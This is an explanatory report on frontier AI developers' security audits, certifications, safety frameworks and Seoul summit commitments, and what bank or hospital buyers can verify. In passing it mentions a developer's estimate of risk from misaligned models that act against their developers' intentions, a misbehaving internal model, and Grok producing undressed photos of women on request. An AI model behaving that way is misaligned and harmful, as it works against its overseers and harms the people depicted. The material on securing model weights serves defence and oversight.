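# What frontier AI developers disclose about safety and security, and what enterprise buyers can verify

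## What AI developers disclose and what it means to verify a claim

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Few of their business customers could build such a model, so a bank or a hospital usually rents one. Its software sends text to servers that the developer runs or hires, and the servers return the model's answer. The customer never has a copy of the model and normally can't inspect the developer's systems or question its staff. It therefore judges the developer mostly by documents, most of which the developer wrote.

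*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. Of the financial firms, 63% run internal workflows on outside models, and 76% use OpenAI's. The most common view among regulators, held by 38%, is that the financial institution bears primary responsibility for a failure. Only 18% of the firms and 16% of the vendors agree. A bank's supervisor may therefore hold it responsible for a model that the bank cannot examine.

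US banks get little official help with verifying AI vendors' claims. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other bank regulators replaced their old guidance on models with the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers validating vendors' products but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks also cannot count on their bargaining power. A risk executive told ProSight, a financial industry association, that vendors who call their models proprietary will normally compromise with a bank, but that a vendor with most of the market "may just say no".

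Hospitals have the same problem. Of 2,174 US hospitals surveyed in 2024, 31.5% already used generative AI in their electronic health records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. *AI Adoption by Health Systems is Outpacing Governance, Infrastructure and Strategy* (2026), from the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC, still described significant gaps in validation and testing.

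### The kinds of document

An audit report, usually a SOC 2 report, contains an independent auditor's signed opinion on a supplier's controls, such as the rules on who may access customer data. Customers' security teams read these reports, and normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement before downloading them from a web page like OpenAI's *Trust Portal*.

A certificate is shorter and public. An accredited body issues it to confirm that a company's management system meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Audits and certificates apply only to the products in their scope, so OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products against three audit programmes.

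Developers write their own safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify severe risks from their models, such as help with making biological weapons, and how they will respond. Anthropic's current framework is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). When it announced an earlier version, Anthropic (2026) called the policy voluntary. The main readers are regulators, researchers and anyone who wants to hold the company to its promises.

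A system card is released with a particular model and describes that model's tests, risks and safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports the results of evaluations run before release. According to Fortune (2025), researchers, experts and policymakers use these cards.

A risk report has a wider scope. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic says it assesses its activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally, and weighs its safeguards alongside what the models can do. It planned a new report every three to six months, so the assessment can change for reasons other than a product launch. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic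 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Governance documents, such as certificates of incorporation and trust agreements, establish who controls a company and for what purpose. Lawyers draft them, and mostly investors read them. A company files a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, and securities law makes the company liable for serious misstatements in it. Anthropic's October 2026 filing has 90 pages on risk, according to ABC News (*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

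These documents depend on one another. A system card may report that a model stayed below a danger threshold, but the safety framework defines that threshold, and a risk report may discuss the remaining risks. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, compares several developers' documents and warns that a reader of a system card may see the outcome without all the steps from evidence to decision. Samadi adds that because the frameworks name the internal steps, an outsider at least knows which assessment and which approval to ask about.

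### Service, model and company

A claim in any of these documents may concern the hosted service, the model or the company. Claims about the service cover whether customer data is safe. Claims about the model cover how it behaves, including how accurate it is, what it refuses and what it does in unexpected situations. Claims about the company cover whether management will keep its commitments once they become expensive. These categories overlap somewhat, since a filter that blocks dangerous requests is part of the service but also changes what a user can get out of the model.

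Good evidence on one of these subjects is weak evidence on the others. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is an example. Its *Security* page states that it is "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant", meaning that an auditor tested its controls over a period of time, and refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to the details. If the audit found no problems, a bank could be fairly comfortable with how xAI handles its data.

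The bank would have learned nothing about Grok's behaviour or about how xAI treats its own promises, because an auditor checking access controls had no reason to look at either. In 2025 the chatbot would undress photos of women when users asked, according to a TechCrunch article that the blog 512 Pixels quotes in *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. xAI also missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for a final safety framework, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out and Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. That July it released Grok 4 without a system card.

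xAI did publish a framework in the end, and xAI (2025) updated it on 30 December of that year, so the missed deadline is evidence about the company's conduct in 2025 and no longer about a missing document. The inference fails in the other direction as well. A supplier that is late with a safety policy may still look after customer data perfectly well.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which someone examines one component and treats the result as a verdict on the whole organisation. They add that a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it. A buyer that checks only the product it pays for could miss such risks, because an intruder or a misbehaving internal model could damage the supplier without first affecting that product.

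### Four grades of evidence

Verifying a claim means reducing how much of it depends on the supplier's word. Buyers can sort evidence into four grades: a company statement, a checkable statement, an inside finding and a buyer's own test.

A company statement is a claim a developer makes about itself without evidence that an outsider can consult. Most of a system card consists of such statements. A security questionnaire that the supplier fills in is also a company statement, even if an outside body hosts it. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, hosts a yes/no questionnaire for Grok in its public registry (*Listings for xAI*, 2026).

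Such statements can still be informative, especially when they are unflattering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a close reading of the August report, found alarming information that the company did not have to reveal, and thought somewhat better of the company for it "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outside readers cannot test that presumption. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage from OpenAI's safety framework that expressly allows the company to redact or summarise what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety. An omission is less serious when readers can see it. The contents page of Anthropic's February report lists one appendix as redacted, so readers can ask about it, but they would see no sign of a finding that was never in the draft.

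A statement is checkable if it can be confirmed or contradicted by public records, such as company registries, court papers, securities filings or old copies of a web page. Checking xAI's deadline required only a calendar. Anthropic's legal purpose was harder to check because the company is a public benefit corporation (a business with a stated social purpose) and does not have to file the yearly public documents that US nonprofits do. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained its certificates of incorporation from the State of Delaware (Willison, 2026). The 2021 version refers to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; later versions, up to 2024, use "for the long term benefit of humanity".

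Those certificates show what Anthropic wrote, but they are no evidence that it acts accordingly. The wording is also so broad that it would be hard to find a record that contradicts it. Checkable statements are most useful when they are specific, such as a commitment to a date, because anyone can see if the company misses it.

An inside finding comes from an independent party that has seen non-public information. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone is not enough to verify claims, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and take expertise to interpret. The weight of an inside finding depends on what the independent party did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three kinds of work in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Assessors may confirm the developer's own tests by rerunning them or reviewing the method. They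 may test the same safety claim with their own methods. Or they may provide expertise the developer lacks, which the Forum concedes is less about evaluating claims. "External testing" in a system card could refer to any of these, so a buyer should find out which.

Even rerunning the tests, the most direct form of verification, has limits. It may require a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. Even then, the results can differ because a model can give different answers to the same question. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant access through private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of an audit. They propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor must take on trust. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within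 days or weeks as the model or the software around it changes.

A buyer can test a model without taking anyone's word for the result by running it on its own cases, say a few hundred old loan files or discharge letters with known answers, and counting the errors. Of 25 health system executives in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 92% said their organisations evaluate outside AI tools before use, though the methods ranged from formal test protocols to small pilots. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports similar figures for older, predictive models, with 82% of hospitals checking accuracy, 74% checking for bias and 79% monitoring the models after installation. Monitoring is easy to neglect, but one respondent told ProSight that a machine learning model may change several times in a day, in which case last month's test was of a different version.

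The buyer's own test is the most direct grade of verification but also the narrowest. A hospital can measure how often a model gets a drug dose wrong, but not whether a thief could copy the model from the developer's servers or what the developer's managers will do if the model fails a safety test a week before launch. The grade a buyer can get depends on what the claim is about.

| Subject of the claim | What a buyer can test itself | What takes inside access | What public records may show |
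|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Login controls, activity logs, settings | Which staff can reach customer data; whether deletion really happens | Known breaches, lawsuits |
| Model | Accuracy and refusals on the buyer's own tasks | How the developer ran its tests for dangerous abilities; unreleased models | Whether a system card came out with the model |
| Company | Very little | How managers reach safety decisions | Missed deadlines, changed policies, legal purpose |

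### Different readers need different information

Business customers are only one audience for these documents, and often not the intended one. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that a company should begin with the decision a reader has to make. Investors allocate capital, so they need to know how AI affects a company's financial position. Governments need evidence of AI's effects on society and the economy to make policy and enforce rules, and researchers need material for work on safety and security. Allison-Hope and Wallace conclude that no single report will satisfy everyone, because some readers care about the model, some about the whole system built around it, and some about the corporation.

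Both have an interest in the matter, since Wallace works at Partnership on AI, whose draft reporting guidance the article discusses, and Allison-Hope counts that organisation among his clients. Their argument holds up without the guidance, though. It rests on an old idea from financial reporting, that information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decision. What is material therefore depends on the reader. Their example is a model's benchmark scores, which may be useful to a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor.

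A prospectus exists to inform people who might buy shares. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, which may be a fair description but is consistent with that purpose. The filing can still be useful to business customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz uses it to explain how the founders will keep control of the company, which bears directly on whether the company will keep its commitments.

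Customers have more practical needs. A bank wants to know which products the audit covered, whether the supplier trains models on the bank's data, and how much notice it will get before the model changes. The bank may soon have to disclose some of this information itself. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), the draft behind the article, is meant for companies in every sector that use AI and covers the whole value chain, including suppliers. A bank that followed it would be reporting to its investors on a model it knows mainly from the developer's documents.

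Regulators also have to consider how many firms depend on the same supplier. In the Cambridge survey, 43% of regulators were concerned about concentration, compared with 28% of financial firms. If three-quarters of firms use one developer's models, a failure at that developer could affect most of the industry at once. A bank would not find that risk in the developer's audit report or system card, even if the developer had been candid.

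## Security audit evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic

When a bank or hospital considers an AI supplier, its security team will usually ask for a SOC 2 report first. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for these reports, and an accounting firm signs the opinion in each one. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer SOC 2 reports to customers. Both also hold certificates under International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards, which involve a different kind of audit.

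### How a SOC 2 examination works

The supplier's management first describes the system it wants the auditor to examine, including the service, the technology and staff behind it, and the controls that protect it. Most suppliers keep this description confidential, but ANS (2025), a British IT services company, publishes its report on its website. The description covers only the managed services part of the business, and ANS provides it to help customers assess the risks of dealing with that system.

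Management also chooses the criteria from five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. It must include at least one, according to the audit firm Schellman's *SOC 2 Guidance Observations and Attestation Update* (2011), written when the format was new. ANS chose only security. Two suppliers can therefore both have SOC 2 reports that cover quite different things.

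Management then signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria. The auditor tests that assertion. Part of the test is whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the supplier met its own service commitments, according to Blanco-Best's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans. A supplier that promises to delete customer data within 90 days can pass by deleting it on day 89, even if the customer wanted it deleted within a week.

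To test a control, an auditor may interview staff, inspect records, watch someone at work or repeat the procedure. Checking every instance would take too long, so the auditor usually takes a sample. Suppose 600 employees left the supplier during the year, and a control requires the supplier to close their accounts within a day. The auditor might pick 25 of them and compare the dates they left with the dates their accounts were closed. If the supplier closed 12 of the 600 accounts (2%) late, there is about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) that the sample would include none of the 12 and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

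If one of the 25 accounts had stayed open for a week, the auditor would record an exception next to the test, and management could add an explanation. A single exception rarely decides the auditor's overall opinion, which also depends on whether other controls made up for the failure. An unqualified, or clean, opinion accepts the controls, a qualified opinion accepts them apart from a stated problem, and an adverse opinion rejects them. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. A report with a clean opinion can still contain a page of exceptions, so a buyer who reads only the opinion may miss the most useful part.

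Buyers should also check that a SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* includes an auditor's anecdote about a supplier whose "SOC 2" had a system description, a list of controls and a management assertion, but no such opinion. The supplier had put the document together itself.

A Type 1 report applies to a single date, and the auditor judges only whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor also judges whether the controls worked throughout that period, and the report includes the auditor's tests and their results. A company could have well-designed controls on the date of a Type 1 report and ignore them afterward, so a Type 2 report is more useful to buyers for most purposes.

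SOC 2 reports are for readers who know enough about the system to interpret them, such as customers, prospective customers and regulators. For the general public, a supplier can order a SOC 3 report on the same subject. According to the accounting firm Moss Adams, a SOC 3 report has a shorter system description and leaves out the auditor's tests and results. It therefore also leaves out any exceptions the auditor found in those tests.

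### What the ISO certificates mean

To get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks, chooses controls and records its choices in a "statement of applicability". An auditor from a certification body then checks that the company has this system for managing security and follows it. Certificates normally last three years, with a lighter check each year. The certificate is a page or two long and contains no test results, which is one reason companies are willing to publish it.

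ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate that January and named the issuer, Schellman Compliance, which the US national accreditation board had accredited. Anthropic listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the certification's key elements. A hurried reader could take this to mean that an outside body had tested Claude and found it behaved as intended.

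ISO 42001 certifies Anthropic's management system rather than its models. The certifier checks that Anthropic has a process for testing its models and acting on the results, but the standard sets no pass mark for those results. Anthropic has replaced the models it was selling in January 2025 several times, which doesn't affect a management certificate but would make a certificate of those models' safety outdated. ISO 27001 has the same limit, since a company with a certified security system can still suffer a break-in.

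### What OpenAI and Anthropic show the public

OpenAI states on its public trust portal that its latest SOC 2 report is Type 2, runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, and covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. Reading the report itself requires a customer account, but OpenAI has made its ISO 27001 certificate public.

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists further credentials, including ISO 42001, privacy and cloud standards related to ISO 27001, and the payment card industry's standard for the parts of ChatGPT that handle payments. OpenAI also writes that the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" its business products. The listing is STAR Level 1, a questionnaire that OpenAI completed itself, as xAI did for Grok. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) shows that OpenAI's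 latest answers date from June 2025. By August 2026 the Alliance had marked them "deprecated" because OpenAI had not updated them in time. The Alliance adds that this does not necessarily indicate non-compliance, and the lapse is minor, but buyers can see it on a public web page.

Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page, which hosts OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025, sets out the report's confidentiality terms in full. Readers may use the report only to evaluate OpenAI's services for their own company. They may share it only with colleagues who need it and have signed similar terms, and they need OpenAI's written consent to show it to anyone outside their company and its affiliates. Such terms are common, and auditors have good reasons to restrict their reports to informed readers. But the terms also prevent a bank that finds a worrying exception from warning other banks, and prevent anyone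 from publishing a comparison of OpenAI's exceptions with Anthropic's.

Anthropic's public list for its commercial products is shorter: ISO 27001, ISO 42001, SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, and a configuration suitable for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The help page with this list gives no audit period or criteria, and it directs customers to the trust portal to request the documents. Anthropic covers consumer plans on a separate page, even when subscribers use them for Claude Code, its programming tool. The commercial list may therefore not cover a bank's programmers if they sign in with personal subscriptions.

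The HIPAA entry also has conditions. In its answers to public-sector customers, Anthropic says it will sign the agreement HIPAA requires for Enterprise plans and direct API customers, but not for the cheaper Team plan. Customers must also agree to have Anthropic store none of their inputs or outputs, and the agreement does not cover some features, such as web search. Another outside assessment, of how Claude Enterprise handles sensitive but unclassified government information, is available only under a confidentiality agreement.

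### Coverage differs by product

OpenAI's compliance coverage varies by product, so "OpenAI is SOC 2 compliant" is too vague to be useful. In its compliance matrix of 28 July 2026, six of the eight enterprise products have ticks for all three programmes: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 (a privacy standard). ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a managed service for customer-facing agents, have only two ticks each. OpenAI's key defines a blank as "not in scope or not applicable". Those are very different for a buyer, who would have to ask OpenAI which one applies. The enterprise table includes no consumer plans.

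OpenAI's pages are also inconsistent about which products its ISO certifications cover. The matrix has ISO ticks for ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers and Codex, a tool for programming and other work. But OpenAI's security page names only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu as supported by the ISO 27001 and 27701 certifications. The shorter list may be out of date. A hospital considering ChatGPT for Healthcare can check the public ISO 27001 certificate, which should state the certification's scope.

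A bank might want to build an assistant for its loan officers on the API Platform, through which a customer's software sends requests to OpenAI's models. The matrix has all three ticks for this product, but the bank should still confirm that this is the product it is buying. If it gets the same model through another company's cloud, that company's audits matter more. Anthropic makes this point about Claude, telling public-sector customers that they maintain compliance through the hosting platform.

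The SOC 2 audits don't cover processing integrity, the category concerned with whether processing is complete, valid and accurate. The bank could learn only a limited amount from it about a loan assistant, even though it may look like the most important category for that use. An auditor could confirm that the system handled every request and returned every answer without establishing that any of the answers was right.

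The audit period ended on 30 June 2026, so by December the tests are at least five months old. Suppliers often cover the months since an audit with a letter from management saying that nothing important has changed, but that is only a company statement. OpenAI's previous audit period ended on 30 June 2025, so there is no gap between the two periods.

To see the exceptions, the bank has to accept the confidentiality terms and read the report. The bank should start with the tests of controls that protect its own data, such as those on staff access and deletion. If the auditor found a failure there, the bank can ask OpenAI to explain the cause and provide evidence of a fix.

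The report should also explain how the auditor treated subcontractors. OpenAI states on its security page that its products run on cloud providers' infrastructure. Under the "inclusive" method, the description covers a subcontractor's controls and the auditor examines them. Under the "carve-out" method, the auditor does not examine those controls, and the bank needs the cloud provider's own audit report to cover them. Anthropic handles a similar problem by contract. It states in its transparency hub that vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certifications.

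A SOC 2 report normally lists the controls that customers must operate themselves. OpenAI's list is in the confidential report, but xAI gives typical advice on its public security page, telling customers not to share API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach the service) between colleagues and to disable any key that may have leaked. If a bank employee pasted a key into public code, a stranger could use the bank's account even if all the supplier's controls worked as designed. The Journal of Accountancy notes that a SOC report helps a customer's management assess risk but does not relieve the customer of responsibility for it.

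### Confirmation from public registers

Buyers can check some claims in government registers without signing anything. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for US federal agencies at three levels, Low, Moderate and High, depending on how much harm a breach could do. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform had reached Moderate, and FedRAMP's public listing confirms the level. Both services were approved through FedRAMP 20x, a faster route that relies more on automated evidence.

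The FedRAMP approval applies to special versions of the two products. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, these versions have additional access restrictions, and API customers must send their requests to a separate government address. The web version of ChatGPT searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live web, and the API lacks OpenAI's image and speech models. A bank using ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise therefore can't count the approval as evidence about its own service.

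The same applies to Anthropic. Its Claude for Government product has FedRAMP High approval, one level above OpenAI's, but Claude Enterprise has no FedRAMP approval, even when bought through Amazon's marketplace. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), which anyone can read, gives Claude Enterprise and the API Level 2 status until April 2029. It also describes Anthropic's production environment as "SOC 2 Type II–assessed", but that passage reads like Anthropic's own entry on a form, so it is weak confirmation of the audit.

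A listing in the FedRAMP register does not always mean approval. In May 2026, FedRAMP listed xAI's Grok for Government with zero authorizations, meaning no federal agency had yet approved it for use. FedScoop reported that xAI was seeking approval at the High level, which would require it to meet more than 400 security controls, with the US Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. Google's Gemini for Government has been certified at the Low level since 21 January 2026, according to its FedRAMP page.

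| Developer | Credentials on its own pages | Public register |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2; ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, 27701 and 42001 | FedRAMP Moderate, government versions only |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Types 1 and 2; ISO 27001 and 42001 | Texas Level 2, Claude Enterprise and API |
| xAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | FedRAMP listing with no authorizations, May 2026 |
| Google | Not checked | FedRAMP Low, Gemini for Government |
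| Microsoft | Not checked | FedRAMP listing with three authorizations, Microsoft 365 for government (GCC High), May 2026 |
| Amazon, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not checked | Not checked |

A company with cells marked "Not checked" may still have that audit evidence, and the large cloud companies almost certainly have a good deal of it. A buyer comparing suppliers should fill in those cells from each company's trust portal before drawing conclusions from the table.

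### When the audit itself is in doubt

Suppliers choose and pay their own auditors, and many use software to collect the audit evidence. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells such software, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent its customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Delve disputes this and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, attributes the similarity between its customers' reports to standard industry templates.

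The allegations remain unproven. The AICPA says in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It promises action against any member found to have broken professional standards, worked without a licence or stayed outside peer review, in which accounting firms inspect each other's work.

The accounting firm's name is on the opinion, so a buyer can look up its licence with the state board of accountancy. IANS points out that companies that relied on a flawed certification may be liable, so an hour spent checking the auditor is probably worth it.

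### What the audits leave out

As in the xAI example, even an honest and thorough audit doesn't cover the model's behaviour. None of the five SOC 2 categories concerns whether a model makes things up, helps a criminal or ignores its instructions. FedRAMP has the same gap. When FedRAMP (2025) began to prioritise conversational AI services, it required demand from at least five large agencies, protection of customer data and features such as single sign-on, but it set no requirement for the model's accuracy or conduct. Anthropic tells government customers that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and that Anthropic's models are software components that run inside them.

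The audits also provide little evidence about whether a capable attacker could steal the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The theft might not affect a bank's own data, but criminals could use the model against the bank and its customers.

If the system description in a SOC 2 examination includes the servers that store the model weights, the auditor will test who can log in to them. But the criteria do not specify how strong an attacker the controls must withstand, so controls that would stop only a casual attempt by an employee could meet the same criteria as controls that would stop a foreign intelligence service.

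RAND, a US research organisation, has developed a scale that rates an AI developer's security by the attackers it can stop. The original 2024 report is summarised on the *Securing AI Model Weights* page of Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. It defines five security levels. Roughly, a developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at level 5 can stop the most capable states even when they make stealing its model weights a top priority. RAND warned that if AI advanced quickly, sufficient security would require large investments, starting immediately.

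*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the scale to the methods and design knowledge behind the models. These are harder to protect than weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. Someone can give away an important technique in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. The RAND team also notes that the measures at the lower levels are close to industry best practice and that most frontier developers may already have them in place.

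Ordinary security audits probably give evidence about those lower levels at most. One would expect a clean SOC 2 report from a developer at level 2 or level 4, so it does little to tell them apart. A buyer concerned about model theft would do better to ask which level the developer claims for its weights, and who has tested that claim by trying to break in.

Someone would still have to verify the answer. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares and rates four ways to oversee AI developers' security. It draws on case studies of seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government and industry. The ratings are judgements based on this evidence, since none of the proposed AI regimes existed to be measured.

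| Approach | How it would work | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A law requires high-risk developers to meet security standards; inspectors visit and government teams try to break in | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | An AI extension of FedRAMP approves developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers agree on standards, and outside auditors check them | Medium to low | Low |
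| Self-regulation with government help | Developers choose their own practices and share information with the government | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues judge that only the government-enforced regime could set requirements strict enough to defend against state attackers. It would also cost developers the most and need an act of Congress. An extended FedRAMP would be easier to introduce because the government could make approval a condition of its contracts. However, it would apply only to developers that want those contracts, and some might forgo them if the requirements were too strict.

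## Safety frameworks promised at the Seoul summit and who published them

Developers' safety frameworks cover the model's behaviour and the theft of its weights, two subjects that security audits largely miss. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before May 2024, and Google DeepMind published one that month. A few days later, companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks, and most of the other frameworks followed.

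### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most of the large American developers signed, as did Mistral AI of France. The British government highlighted two other signers, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

The Seoul commitments are voluntary. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring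 the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. According to a note to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

The companies promised less about outside checks. They agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework, so a company that involves no outsiders could keep the promise by saying so. Companies may also withhold commercially sensitive details, and may change their approach over time if they publish their reasons.

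Four more companies signed later. The UK government records on its page for the commitments that it added new names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

### Who published a framework

METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which companies have published safety frameworks. The March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies. The December edition lists the same twelve, so no other signer had published a framework in the nine months between.

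METR's web index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also names the signers that have published nothing. It is out of date in places, since it still lists Meta's and xAI's frameworks under titles that both companies have dropped. METR's newer index, *Published company policies*, covers Anthropic's policy up to version 3.4. For the other large developers, the companies' own documents are a better guide. They include the version list on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its older Preparedness Framework.

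| Developer | Framework | First published | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Version 3.4, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Before May 2024 | Version 2, plus the Frontier Governance Framework (undated) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | By March 2025 | Version 2, 8 April 2026 |
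| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | February 2026 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | February 2025, as a draft | 30 June 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Not checked after December 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Not checked after December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By March 2025 | Not checked after December 2025 |
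| Naver, G42, Magic | One framework each | By March 2025 | Not checked after December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None | – | A web search in late 2026 finds none |
| Zhipu AI, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI, MiniMax | None on METR's index | – | Not checked after December 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of existing AI governance only | – | Not checked after December 2025 |
| Samsung | On-device AI Safety Framework only | – | Not checked after December 2025 |

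Ten of the 16 original signers published a framework for severe risks. Of the four companies that signed later, Nvidia and Magic published one, and 01.AI and MiniMax did not.

Mistral's missing framework matters most to European buyers that prefer a European supplier. Mistral promised a framework by February 2025 and, nearly two years later, still hasn't published one. This is good evidence that it broke its promise, but weaker evidence about its models, which it may well test without publishing how. A bank considering Mistral should ask for any internal policy, and should count a refusal to share it against the company more heavily than the lack of a published framework.

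Some companies published a framework by the deadline but did not fully keep the promise. xAI's first framework, xAI (2025), is marked "Draft" and has the Paris summit's opening date in its file name. It met the deadline but applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered none of xAI's existing products. The full version, xAI (2025), came out on 20 August, more than three months after xAI's own deadline. A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the 16 signers had not fully kept the promise. Its examples included xAI, Mistral and Meta, although Meta had published a framework.

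### What the frameworks have in common

Most frameworks follow the same basic procedure, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a fairly clear example. Google first defines thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

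Google then tests its models for signs that they are getting close to a critical level. It runs these tests before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, and gives the model tools and extra computing power to avoid underestimating its abilities. It also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, in case a model crosses that level before the next round of tests.

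If a model reaches a critical level, Google adds safeguards, which may include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, verifying users and tightening security around the weights. Staff write a "safety case", an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google releases the model only after someone inside the company has accepted the safety case.

Google uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well developers should protect model weights. It recommends "level 2+" for models that reach its thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks, meaning RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Google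 may decide that lower security is adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Buyers therefore still have to ask Google how well it protects its weights today.

In its December 2025 comparison, METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
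| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
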